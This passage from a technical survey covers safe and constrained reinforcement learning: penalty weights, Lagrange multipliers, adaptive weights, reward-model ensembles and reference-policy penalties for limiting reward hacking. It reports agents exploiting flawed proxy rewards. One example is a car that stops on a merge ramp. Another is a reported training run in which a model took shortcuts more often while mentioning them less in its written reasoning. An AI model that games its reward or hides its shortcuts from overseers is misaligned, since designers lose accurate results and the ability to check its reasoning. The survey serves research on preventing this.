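or R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step, and D is the longest expected time before an episode ends. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choice of policy affects its chance of ending safely. In the chain, D = 2 and C = 1, which gives −2. If the choice of policy changed that chance by only 25 percentage points, the limit would be −8, because a penalty of 8 that comes 25% more often costs 2 on average.

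Designers rarely know D or C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent set the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest returns it has predicted so far. This method treats C as 1, but in a more random environment the penalty keeps growing when the agent ends up in unsafe states. In a grid world with lava, small penalties left the agent unsafe and very large ones slowed its learning.

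Discounting raises the limit when the harm comes late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that stays in an unsafe state for ever and pays C at every step. (This C is a cost, unrelated to controllability.) In the worst case, an unsafe choice earns the highest reward for H steps before the harm arrives, while the safe choice earns the lowest reward for ever. Comparing the two returns gives

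$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the harm occurs after 10 steps and 1.73 if it occurs after 100.

### A limit on average cost

These penalties make the agent minimise the chance of harm, however much reward it gives up. Designers often accept some cost and limit its average. Suppose a risky policy has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe policy has reward 0.4 and cost 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.5. An agent that follows the risky policy with probability x, and the safe one otherwise, has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.6x and an expected cost of x. The best policy within the limit has x = 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.7.

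Each extra unit of permitted cost would add 0.6 to the best reward. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of violation at which obeying the limit is just worthwhile. A designer seldom knows it but can bound it with any policy that stays clearly within the limit. Let R\* be the best reward within the limit, R_s the safe policy's reward, and ξ its margin, the amount by which its cost falls below the limit. Give every policy a score equal to its reward plus λ times its margin, counting a violation as a negative margin. At the multiplier λ\*, no policy scores more than R\*. The safe policy scores R_s + λ\*ξ, so

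$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R^* - R_s}{\xi} = \frac{0.7 - 0.4}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this bound for tasks with many steps. Here the bound equals the multiplier, because the best mixture uses the safe policy itself. A worse safe policy gives a looser bound. If the designer knew only a policy with reward 0.1 and cost 0.4, the bound would be 0.6/0.1 = 6.

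R\* is usually unknown too, but the highest possible reward can replace it. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most 1/ξ (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*). In one of the paper's experiments, an agent picks a controller for a simulated drone and must limit how far the drone overshoots its target height on average. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. The bound at 0.5 cm was about 350, because even the most careful choice of controllers overshot by 0.44 cm, which left almost no margin.

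For language models, a safe policy is easy to find. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same bound and suggests that the safe policy could be a model that refuses anything potentially unsafe.

### Indifference at the critical weight

Knowing the multiplier exactly may still not be enough. If the designer subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, the agent in the worked case maximises

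$$0.4 + 0.6x - \lambda x = 0.4 + (0.6 - \lambda)x.$$

When the weight λ on the cost is below 0.6, the agent always takes the risky option, and when it is above 0.6, the agent always takes the safe one. At 0.6 every mixture of the two earns 0.4 after the penalty, so the agent is indifferent. No fixed weight therefore gives it a reason to choose the mixture worth 0.7 over the others.

*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed weight is enough to solve a problem with a limit. The best policy under a limit may have to choose some actions at random, but adding a penalty with a fixed weight produces an ordinary reward, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

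*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer places and as much as possible in the middle one. From the middle it can move to either outer place, and from an outer place it can stay or go back to the middle. Choosing each move by coin toss satisfies the requirement exactly. If the agent earns 1 in every place, its reward is constant, so all policies tie, including one that never visits one of the outer places. Any other fixed weights lead to policies that violate the requirement.

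A KL penalty changes this, because it makes the agent's objective curved. Suppose the reference model takes the risky option 90% of the time and β = 0.1. The best policy then satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = 9\,e^{(0.6-\lambda)/0.1},$$

and a weight of 0.82 gives the half-and-half mixture. Wachi and colleagues rely on this property. They prove that the best policy within the limit is the policy trained for helpfulness alone, with the probability of each answer adjusted according to its safety score and the multiplier. They can therefore train for helpfulness first and for safety afterwards. The weight still has to be accurate. In the worked case, a weight of 0.72 raises the risky share to 73%, and a weight of 0.92 lowers it to 27%.

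### Penalising only the excess

Without a KL penalty, a designer can penalise only the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit. The agent then maximises

$$0.4 + 0.6x - \kappa\,\max(0,\; x - 0.5).$$

Up to x = 0.5, more risk adds reward and has no penalty. Beyond that point, each further unit adds 0.6 and costs κ.

| Weight | Penalty on all cost | Penalty on the excess over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
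| 0.5 | Always risky (reward 1, cost 1) | Always risky (reward 1, cost 1) |
| 0.6 | Indifferent between all mixtures | Indifferent between all mixtures that are risky at least half the time |
| 0.7 | Always safe (reward 0.4, cost 0) | Risky half the time (reward 0.7, cost 0.5) |
| 5 | Always safe (reward 0.4, cost 0) | Risky half the time (reward 0.7, cost 0.5) |

Such a penalty is called exact, because every weight κ above the multiplier λ\* leads to the same policy as the limit itself. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves this in general. A policy that exceeds the limit by e earns at most R\* + λ\*e, so if κ is greater than λ\*, the penalty κe is larger than the extra reward. The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on the multiplier, which the safe policy supplies.

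In practice the weight κ should be well above the multiplier λ\*, because training never finds the exact optimum. By the same argument, if the trained policy's score is s below the best, its cost can exceed the limit by at most s/(κ − λ\*). With s = 0.01 and λ\* = 0.6, that is 0.1 at κ = 0.7 but only 0.017 at κ = 1.2. For this reason, Ding and colleagues require a weight of at least twice the multiplier.

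The penalty has to apply to the policy's average cost. A single run costs either 0 or 1, so penalizing each run's own excess would subtract 0.5κ from the reward of every risky run and nothing from that of a safe one. This would again penalize all cost, and the agent would switch from always risky to always safe at κ = 1.2. A checker that scores answers one at a time therefore can't apply an exact penalty to an average.

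*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the penalty to a language model's average cost during training, so each update pushes the cost down only while the average is over the limit. To guarantee that the average exceeds the limit by at most ε, the penalty weight must be at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. If the reward is at most 1 and the allowed excess is 0.01, the weight must be at least 100. The required weight is this high because the guarantee doesn't take into account how far below the limit a safe policy's cost would be. The developers used a moderate fixed weight, so the guarantee does not strictly cover their models.

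A penalty weight above the multiplier is also guaranteed to be exact only if the agent can mix policies. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example without mixing: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The multiplier is 0.58, but a penalty on the excess gives the right answer only if its weight is above 1.73. With a penalty on all of sin x, the solution jumps from one end of the range to the other at a weight of 1.

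### Adjusting the weight during training

Instead of fixing a weight, a developer can let the training process find it. After each round the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{cost} - \text{limit})\big),$$

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) changes the weight much more slowly than the policy, so that the agent has time to adapt to each value.

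In the worked case, with η = 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, an agent that adapts fully in each round always takes the risky option at first. The weight rises by 0.05 per round and reaches 0.6 after 12 rounds, all of which exceed the cost limit. It then hovers around 0.6 while the agent switches between always risky and always safe. The agent's average cost approaches 0.5 and its average reward 0.7, but no single round uses the best mixture of the two options. If the developer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy will be either always risky or always safe.

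Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that the sequence of policies meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best reward, but the latest policy need not do either. They solve this by training a policy that takes the current weight as an input, and by continuing to update the weight after deployment. The agent then has to measure its costs for as long as it runs.

The rule also reacts slowly, because the weight reflects the sum of all past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe how this makes the cost overshoot the limit and oscillate. They add a term for the current violation and another for its trend, as in thermostats and cruise controls. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both the original rule and this extended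 one as special cases of a controller that also estimates outside disturbances.

Pandit and colleagues avoid the build-up by setting the weight in each round to the smallest value that brings the estimated cost within the limit. If the estimated cost jumps across the limit at some weight, their method mixes the policies on either side of the jump, which no fixed weight could do in the worked case. On the drone task and a building-control task, its total violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of two methods that accumulate past violations. Each task had only one choice per episode, so the result may not hold for longer tasks.

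Their method still needs a cap on the weight, which they set to 2/ξ using a known safe policy. In the building task, the multiplier was 0.31. With a cap of 0.1, discomfort stayed at almost three times its limit. Caps of 5 and 10 worked equally well, and energy use was slightly higher with a cap of 100.

Adaptive weights are easier to set up than fixed ones when the designer has a definite limit to meet. Ramirez and colleagues compared them on a classification task outside reinforcement learning, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for updating an adaptive weight. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but none of the fixed weights did. A finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but it would have taken more training runs.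 Ramirez and colleagues still recommend fixed penalties for preferences that have no definite threshold.

Results on simulated robots are more mixed. Milosevic and colleagues tested a variant of the excess penalty that also lets each update use only 5% of the remaining room below the limit. It ended within the limit on six of eight tasks, compared with four for the ordinary adaptive weight and five for the version by Stooke and colleagues. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, the excess penalty variant and the ordinary adaptive weight both stayed within the limit, but the ordinary adaptive weight earned about 23% more reward.

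An adaptive weight can fail badly if no policy satisfies the limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible in its environment. The weight kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Rescaling the weights to keep them bounded prevented the collapse.

A simple cap serves the same purpose, but someone has to choose its value. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weight keeps adjusting while a trained agent runs. The developers first ran trained agents with eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. They set the cap at the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return, which gave caps from 1 to 30. When the trained agents ran with an adjustable weight on the training tasks,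 the average weight peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap.

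## Mixing several rewards to prevent distorted optimisation

A ceiling or a well-chosen weight limits how far an agent will go to increase one part of its reward. Neither helps when the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, or scores it wrongly. Designers then combine several rewards, hoping that an answer which exploits the errors of one will score badly on another. How well this works depends on how they combine the rewards and whether the errors differ.

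### Wrong weights and missing qualities

In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID response, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies were misweighted, meaning they included the right qualities in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration. Others replaced or dropped a quality, for example by using average speed instead of commuting time. One measured the right quality in only part of the road network.

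They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly. In one simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The people in the stopped car got nowhere, but average speed rose because the cars already on the highway outnumbered it and went faster if nobody merged.

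Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward as the networks grew, compared with three of the four that replaced or dropped a quality. Misweighting still caused harm in Riverraid, where a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement lowered the true reward when training ran for longer. These results come from nine hand-built cases with small networks, so they don't establish a general rate of failure.

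Leaving a quality out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed that when all the qualities draw on the same limited resources, an agent that settles at the best point for its reward drives every omitted quality to its lowest possible level. If an omitted quality were any higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources for a rewarded quality, which would raise its reward.

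Their example is a system that recommends posts. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, because users have limited attention. Suppose the two rewarded scores start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8, and no score can fall below zero. As the agent shifts attention to the rewarded qualities, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

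A small weight on the neglected qualities already changes where the agent ends up.

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Halving the weight reduces the total by 5%, while omitting the two qualities reduces it by 29%. This fits the milder results for misweighting above. The exact figures depend on the shape of the trade-off.

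The loss can be much larger if an omitted quality can fall far below zero. The total would never change if each point of revenue took exactly one point of well-being, but if each further point takes more well-being than the last, the total eventually falls and keeps falling as long as there is well-being left to lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete reward can push the total below any level, provided that gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited fall in any quality. They propose that the designer check the results and revise the reward at intervals.

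### Weighted sums

The simplest way to include every quality is to add up the rewards with weights:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k.$$

When several rewards are mixed, no quality has a weight of zero, and an error in one reward counts only for its share. However, changing the weights is an unreliable way to steer training. *GDPO* reports that lowering the weight on short answers changed little, and a weight can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models that learned to write process models, which are formal descriptions of the steps in a piece of work. When syntax had 60% of the reward's weight, the syntax score was 0.662, against 0.926 under another weighting, because the model had settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the syntax rules. The paper attributes this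 to the lopsided weights, which it says made the reward less informative. A Llama model did not respond to the weights as intended in any configuration, while a Qwen model responded in part.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights by how consistent each reward is. A large language model rated answers to sensitive questions under ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy. For each rule they computed the entropy H of its ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale. Rules with high entropy were worse at picking out the answer that people preferred. The correlation was −0.96 in one dataset and −0.84 in another. They therefore set

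$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with τ = 2 by default. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of 62% and 38%. The resulting reward model beat equal weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

The formula would give the largest weight to a rule that scores every answer the same, even though that rule can't separate any two answers. This happens because the rule's entropy is zero. Ranking a fixed set of answers is also an easier test than withstanding an agent that trains to raise the score.

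### Partial credit for slow programs

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied a sum of verified rewards. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, where a program must give the right output and run fast enough on large inputs. Each training run used one of six pass-or-fail rewards. The loosest gave 1 for passing every test with an input shorter than 100 characters, the next raised the limit to 1,000, and so on up to the full set of tests.

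On hard problems, a looser reward led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and a stricter one led to more wrong answers. The share of problems solved barely changed. The runs therefore showed a trade-off between correctness and efficiency.

Partial credit looks like a way around this. Zheng and colleagues gave a program one sixth of a point for each of the six limits it passed, which is the same as averaging the six rewards:

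$$R_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k} R_k.$$

Models trained on this mixture followed the existing trade-off. A smoother version, which gave credit based on the length of the shortest input the program failed, also followed it but did slightly worse.

Suppose a slow but reliable method passes three of the six limits, while a fast, clever one passes all of them with probability q but otherwise fails even the smallest tests and earns nothing. Under the strictest reward the slow method earns nothing, so any chance of success justifies trying the fast one. Under the loosest reward the slow method already earns 1, so the risk isn't worth taking. Partial credit gives the slow method 0.5, so the fast one is the better choice only if q is above 50%. This suggests that partial credit changes how much risk the agent is rewarded for taking, without making either method work better.

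Zheng and colleagues give a related argument that assumes training with a KL penalty. The best policy then weights each answer by e raised to R/β, so averaging the six rewards gives the geometric average of the policies that would be best for each reward alone. They offer this only as intuition, since their training had no KL penalty.

When a program failed, a second prompt showed the model its failed code and a summary of the test results, and asked for another attempt. In the 32-billion-parameter setting without tools, this new information reduced both kinds of failure rather than trading one for the other. The model solved 62.6% of all benchmark problems on the first try, against 61.2% for a control that got extra attempts without the failed code. Gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

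The sweep varies how strict the verified reward is. It does not show how large the verified reward's share of a mixture must be to stop an agent from exploiting an unverified part, such as a style score.

### The mean or minimum of several reward models

When the reward is a learned model, designers can train several and combine their scores, which makes an ensemble. Suppose five reward models give an off-topic answer scores of 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, while all five give a decent answer 0.5. An agent that trained on the first model alone would choose the off-topic answer. The combined scores for that answer are all below 0.5:

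| Rule | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 |
| Median | −1 |
| Minimum | −1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −1.8 |

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules. A reward model has no fixed zero, so the minimum of several models' scores is meaningless unless the scores are first put on a common scale. The paper therefore added a small training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

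Researchers pretrained five T5 language models, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. They disagreed much more about answers that had been optimised for high reward, by training or selection, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

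In one test, reward models picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary from the original model. The larger model preferred the pick 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with the mean of five from different runs. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, though the plain minimum was generally the weakest. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so these figures may be too high. A separate language model that had not seen the data found more cases where further training made the answers worse.

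### Why reward models with the same blind spot don't correct each other

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ. If each of M reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Averaging five models with unrelated errors leaves 20% of the variance. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, 84% remains, and adding more models cannot bring it below 80%. Taking the minimum has the same weakness, because if all five models overrate an answer by 2 points, the lowest score is also 2 points too high.

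Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% when the reward came from the ensemble, and also when it came from any one of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length when they were rewarded for quality. When they were rewarded for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has less room for mistakes. The reward models had all learned from the same examples, and they extrapolated in the same direction far from those examples.

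Disagreement between models is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the weight of a reward wherever value estimates or annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in grid worlds. The annotators were simulated. The method assumes that the amount of disagreement limits the size of an error, which fails when there is a shared blind spot, because the error is large but the disagreement is zero.

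Adding a different kind of evidence helps more than adding judges of the same kind. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on both overall preferences and separate scores for individual qualities. The separate scores made the model harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, where the researchers found that leading defences struggle. The preferences made up for the shortage of good data on individual qualities. Their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a baseline ten times its size.

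### Merging the parameters

An ensemble has to run every member on every answer. A cheaper option is to average the parameters of the reward models and run the single model that results:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_m w_m\,\theta_m, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

WARM, which was compared earlier with Preference As Reward, averages the parameters of several reward models, giving each model equal weight. The models must start training from the same parameters, because averaging unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. If only one model has an unusual scoring bias, averaging reduces its effect.

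*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) instead merges parts of a single model. It copies some of the model's layers into eight "experts", one of which is always active, while a router sends each token to a few of the others. After training, it averages the experts into one ordinary model, weighting each according to how much the router used it.

They used the result to train small language models with PPO and no KL penalty, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgement. With an ordinary reward model, the stand-in's score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged one, it kept improving apart from a small decline late in training. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged version also beat the mean and worst-case ensembles, and beat WARM when at least four experts were active. However, its agreement with people was weak. On two sets of human comparisons, the best merged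 version of that size agreed with them 57.6% and 60.8% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Fu and Xue accept that neither ensembles nor parameter averages can prevent reward hacking when the members share the same errors. Merging the members into one model also removes the disagreement between them, which is the only warning an ensemble gives.

### Making a sum require every quality

In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a failure on another. Gating one reward on another, as in the experiments on answer length, prevents this for conditions that are clearly met or unmet. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformation that does something similar for graded scores.

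They call an answer good in some respect if a person would prefer it to a reference answer in that respect. As in Preference As Reward, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, which gives the combined reward

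$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^u, which equals the probability that the answer is good in every respect. In the paper's example, people would prefer answer X to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness. For answer Y the figures are 45% and 99%.

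| Combined score | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Minimum of raw scores | 2.20 | −0.20 |

The raw sums are equal, so training would not favour either answer. The transformed sum makes X about 1.8 times as likely relative to the reference model.

The transformation also acts as a soft ceiling on the reward for each quality. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer ten times as likely under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under transformed ones. The reference therefore has to be an already good answer. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th-percentile score among 64 sampled answers, and for harmlessness it was a stock refusal. In experiments with small reward models, the transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every strength of the KL penalty.

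The log-sigmoid curve flattens only above the reference. The reward keeps falling below it, so a single mistaken low score can give a good answer a low combined reward. The log-sigmoid also failed to stop over-training in the earlier comparison of ceilings.

The independence assumption can fail too. Suppose one answer has a 0.7 probability of being good on each of two qualities, and another has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. The products are 0.49 and 0.495, so the rule slightly favours the second. But if the two qualities occur together almost as often as these probabilities allow, the first answer is good on both about 70% of the time and the second only about 50%.

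### Weights that follow unmet criteria

Many developers now have an AI judge score each answer on a list of criteria, called a rubric. Easy criteria such as fluency soon reach high scores while harder ones lag behind, and fixed weights keep paying for the easy ones. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, move the weight as training goes on. For each criterion they estimate P, the average score that the better answers in the current group already achieve, as a share of the maximum. The new weight is

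$$w_k \;\propto\; w_k^{\text{base}}\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{2},$$

where ε is a small constant. They rescale the weights so that the total stays the same. If three criteria have equal base weights and stand at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they end up with about 2%, 7% and 91% of the weight.

They compared this with four fixed rules on three Qwen models. The table gives the average over six benchmarks.

| Rule for combining criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
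|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto if a hard rule fails | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights set by a language model | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Adaptive, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Adaptive, starting from the language model's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The better adaptive version beat the best fixed rule by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The veto and the minimum did worse than plain sums, probably because they reward progress only on the weakest criterion.

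One risk of adaptive weights is that the formula raises the weight of an unmet criterion whether the criterion is hard or the judge can't score it properly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked the decisions of one judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a panel of stronger judges. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, weighted by importance, the share that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Only unanimous rejections count as errors, so the real shares are probably higher. Using a stronger judge lowered the error rate but did not eliminate errors.

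The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that training against an AI judge passes on the judge's blind spots, and that repeated rounds in which the model and the judge adapt to each other can leave them with shared blind spots. Adding a penalty to the mixture has a similar limit. In a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google found that an accidental penalty on shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less often but take them more often without saying so.

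### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

The methods so far try to make the reward more accurate. Another approach is to limit the agent to behaviour for which the reward is already accurate. The designer usually has a reference policy in mind, such as ordinary human driving or the language model before reinforcement learning, and chose the proxy reward because it works well under that policy.

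*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of correlation. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. On this definition, a reward unrelated to the goal can't be hacked, because it isn't a proxy. A chatbot that pads its answers but still earns more true reward than its reference model isn't hacking either, though some designers would dispute this.

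The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure all rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder W, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy can raise the average of W by at most √χ², where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

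and μ(s, a) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. Whatever proxy gain is left over must come from the true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The method therefore maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ². λ is √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the proxy, where r is the correlation, so it is 0.6 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.31 for a correlation of 0.95.

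The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

| How often the reference policy does it | KL divergence | √χ² | Proxy gain needed for the guarantee at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.54 standard deviations |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 9.99 | 6.0 standard deviations |

It also matters in longer tasks that μ counts the states the agent reaches, while the usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of insulin dosing, where the proxy includes the price of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in each decision, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

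They trained agents in five environments, with five runs per setting. Three of the environments come from Pan and colleagues. The fourth is a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model, and the fifth is a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and blood sugar.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
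|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference policy. The χ² penalty improved on the reference policy in every task, while the KL penalty on actions made almost no difference in the pandemic and blood sugar tasks. For the chatbot, whose episodes have one step, counting states changes nothing, and the two penalties differ little. The results overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because each row uses the strength that performed best under the true reward, which a designer can't measure.

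In the pandemic column, the best penalty tested, a KL penalty on the states the agent visits, reached −10.24, while an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65. A penalty that prevents hacking by keeping the agent close to a reference policy can therefore also rule out most of the possible improvement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticises the KL penalty for the same reason. Its method lets the policy move away from the reference, but subtracts an estimate of the reward model's prediction error from the objective, which steers each update towards answers on which the reward model is still accurate.

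*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition of a correlated proxy and stops trusting the proxy itself. The agent maximises its return under the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{R \,:\, \text{corr}(R,\,\tilde R)\, =\, r} \; J(\pi, R),$$

where R̃ is the proxy and J(π, R) is the return of policy π under R. An ensemble takes its minimum over a handful of trained models, which may all be wrong in the same way. This minimum covers every reward function that the correlation allows, so a shared blind spot offers no way out. The method improved worst-case reward in five test environments. It still depends on a number that the designer has to guess, because if the true correlation is lower than r, the true reward may lie outside the set that the agent trained against.
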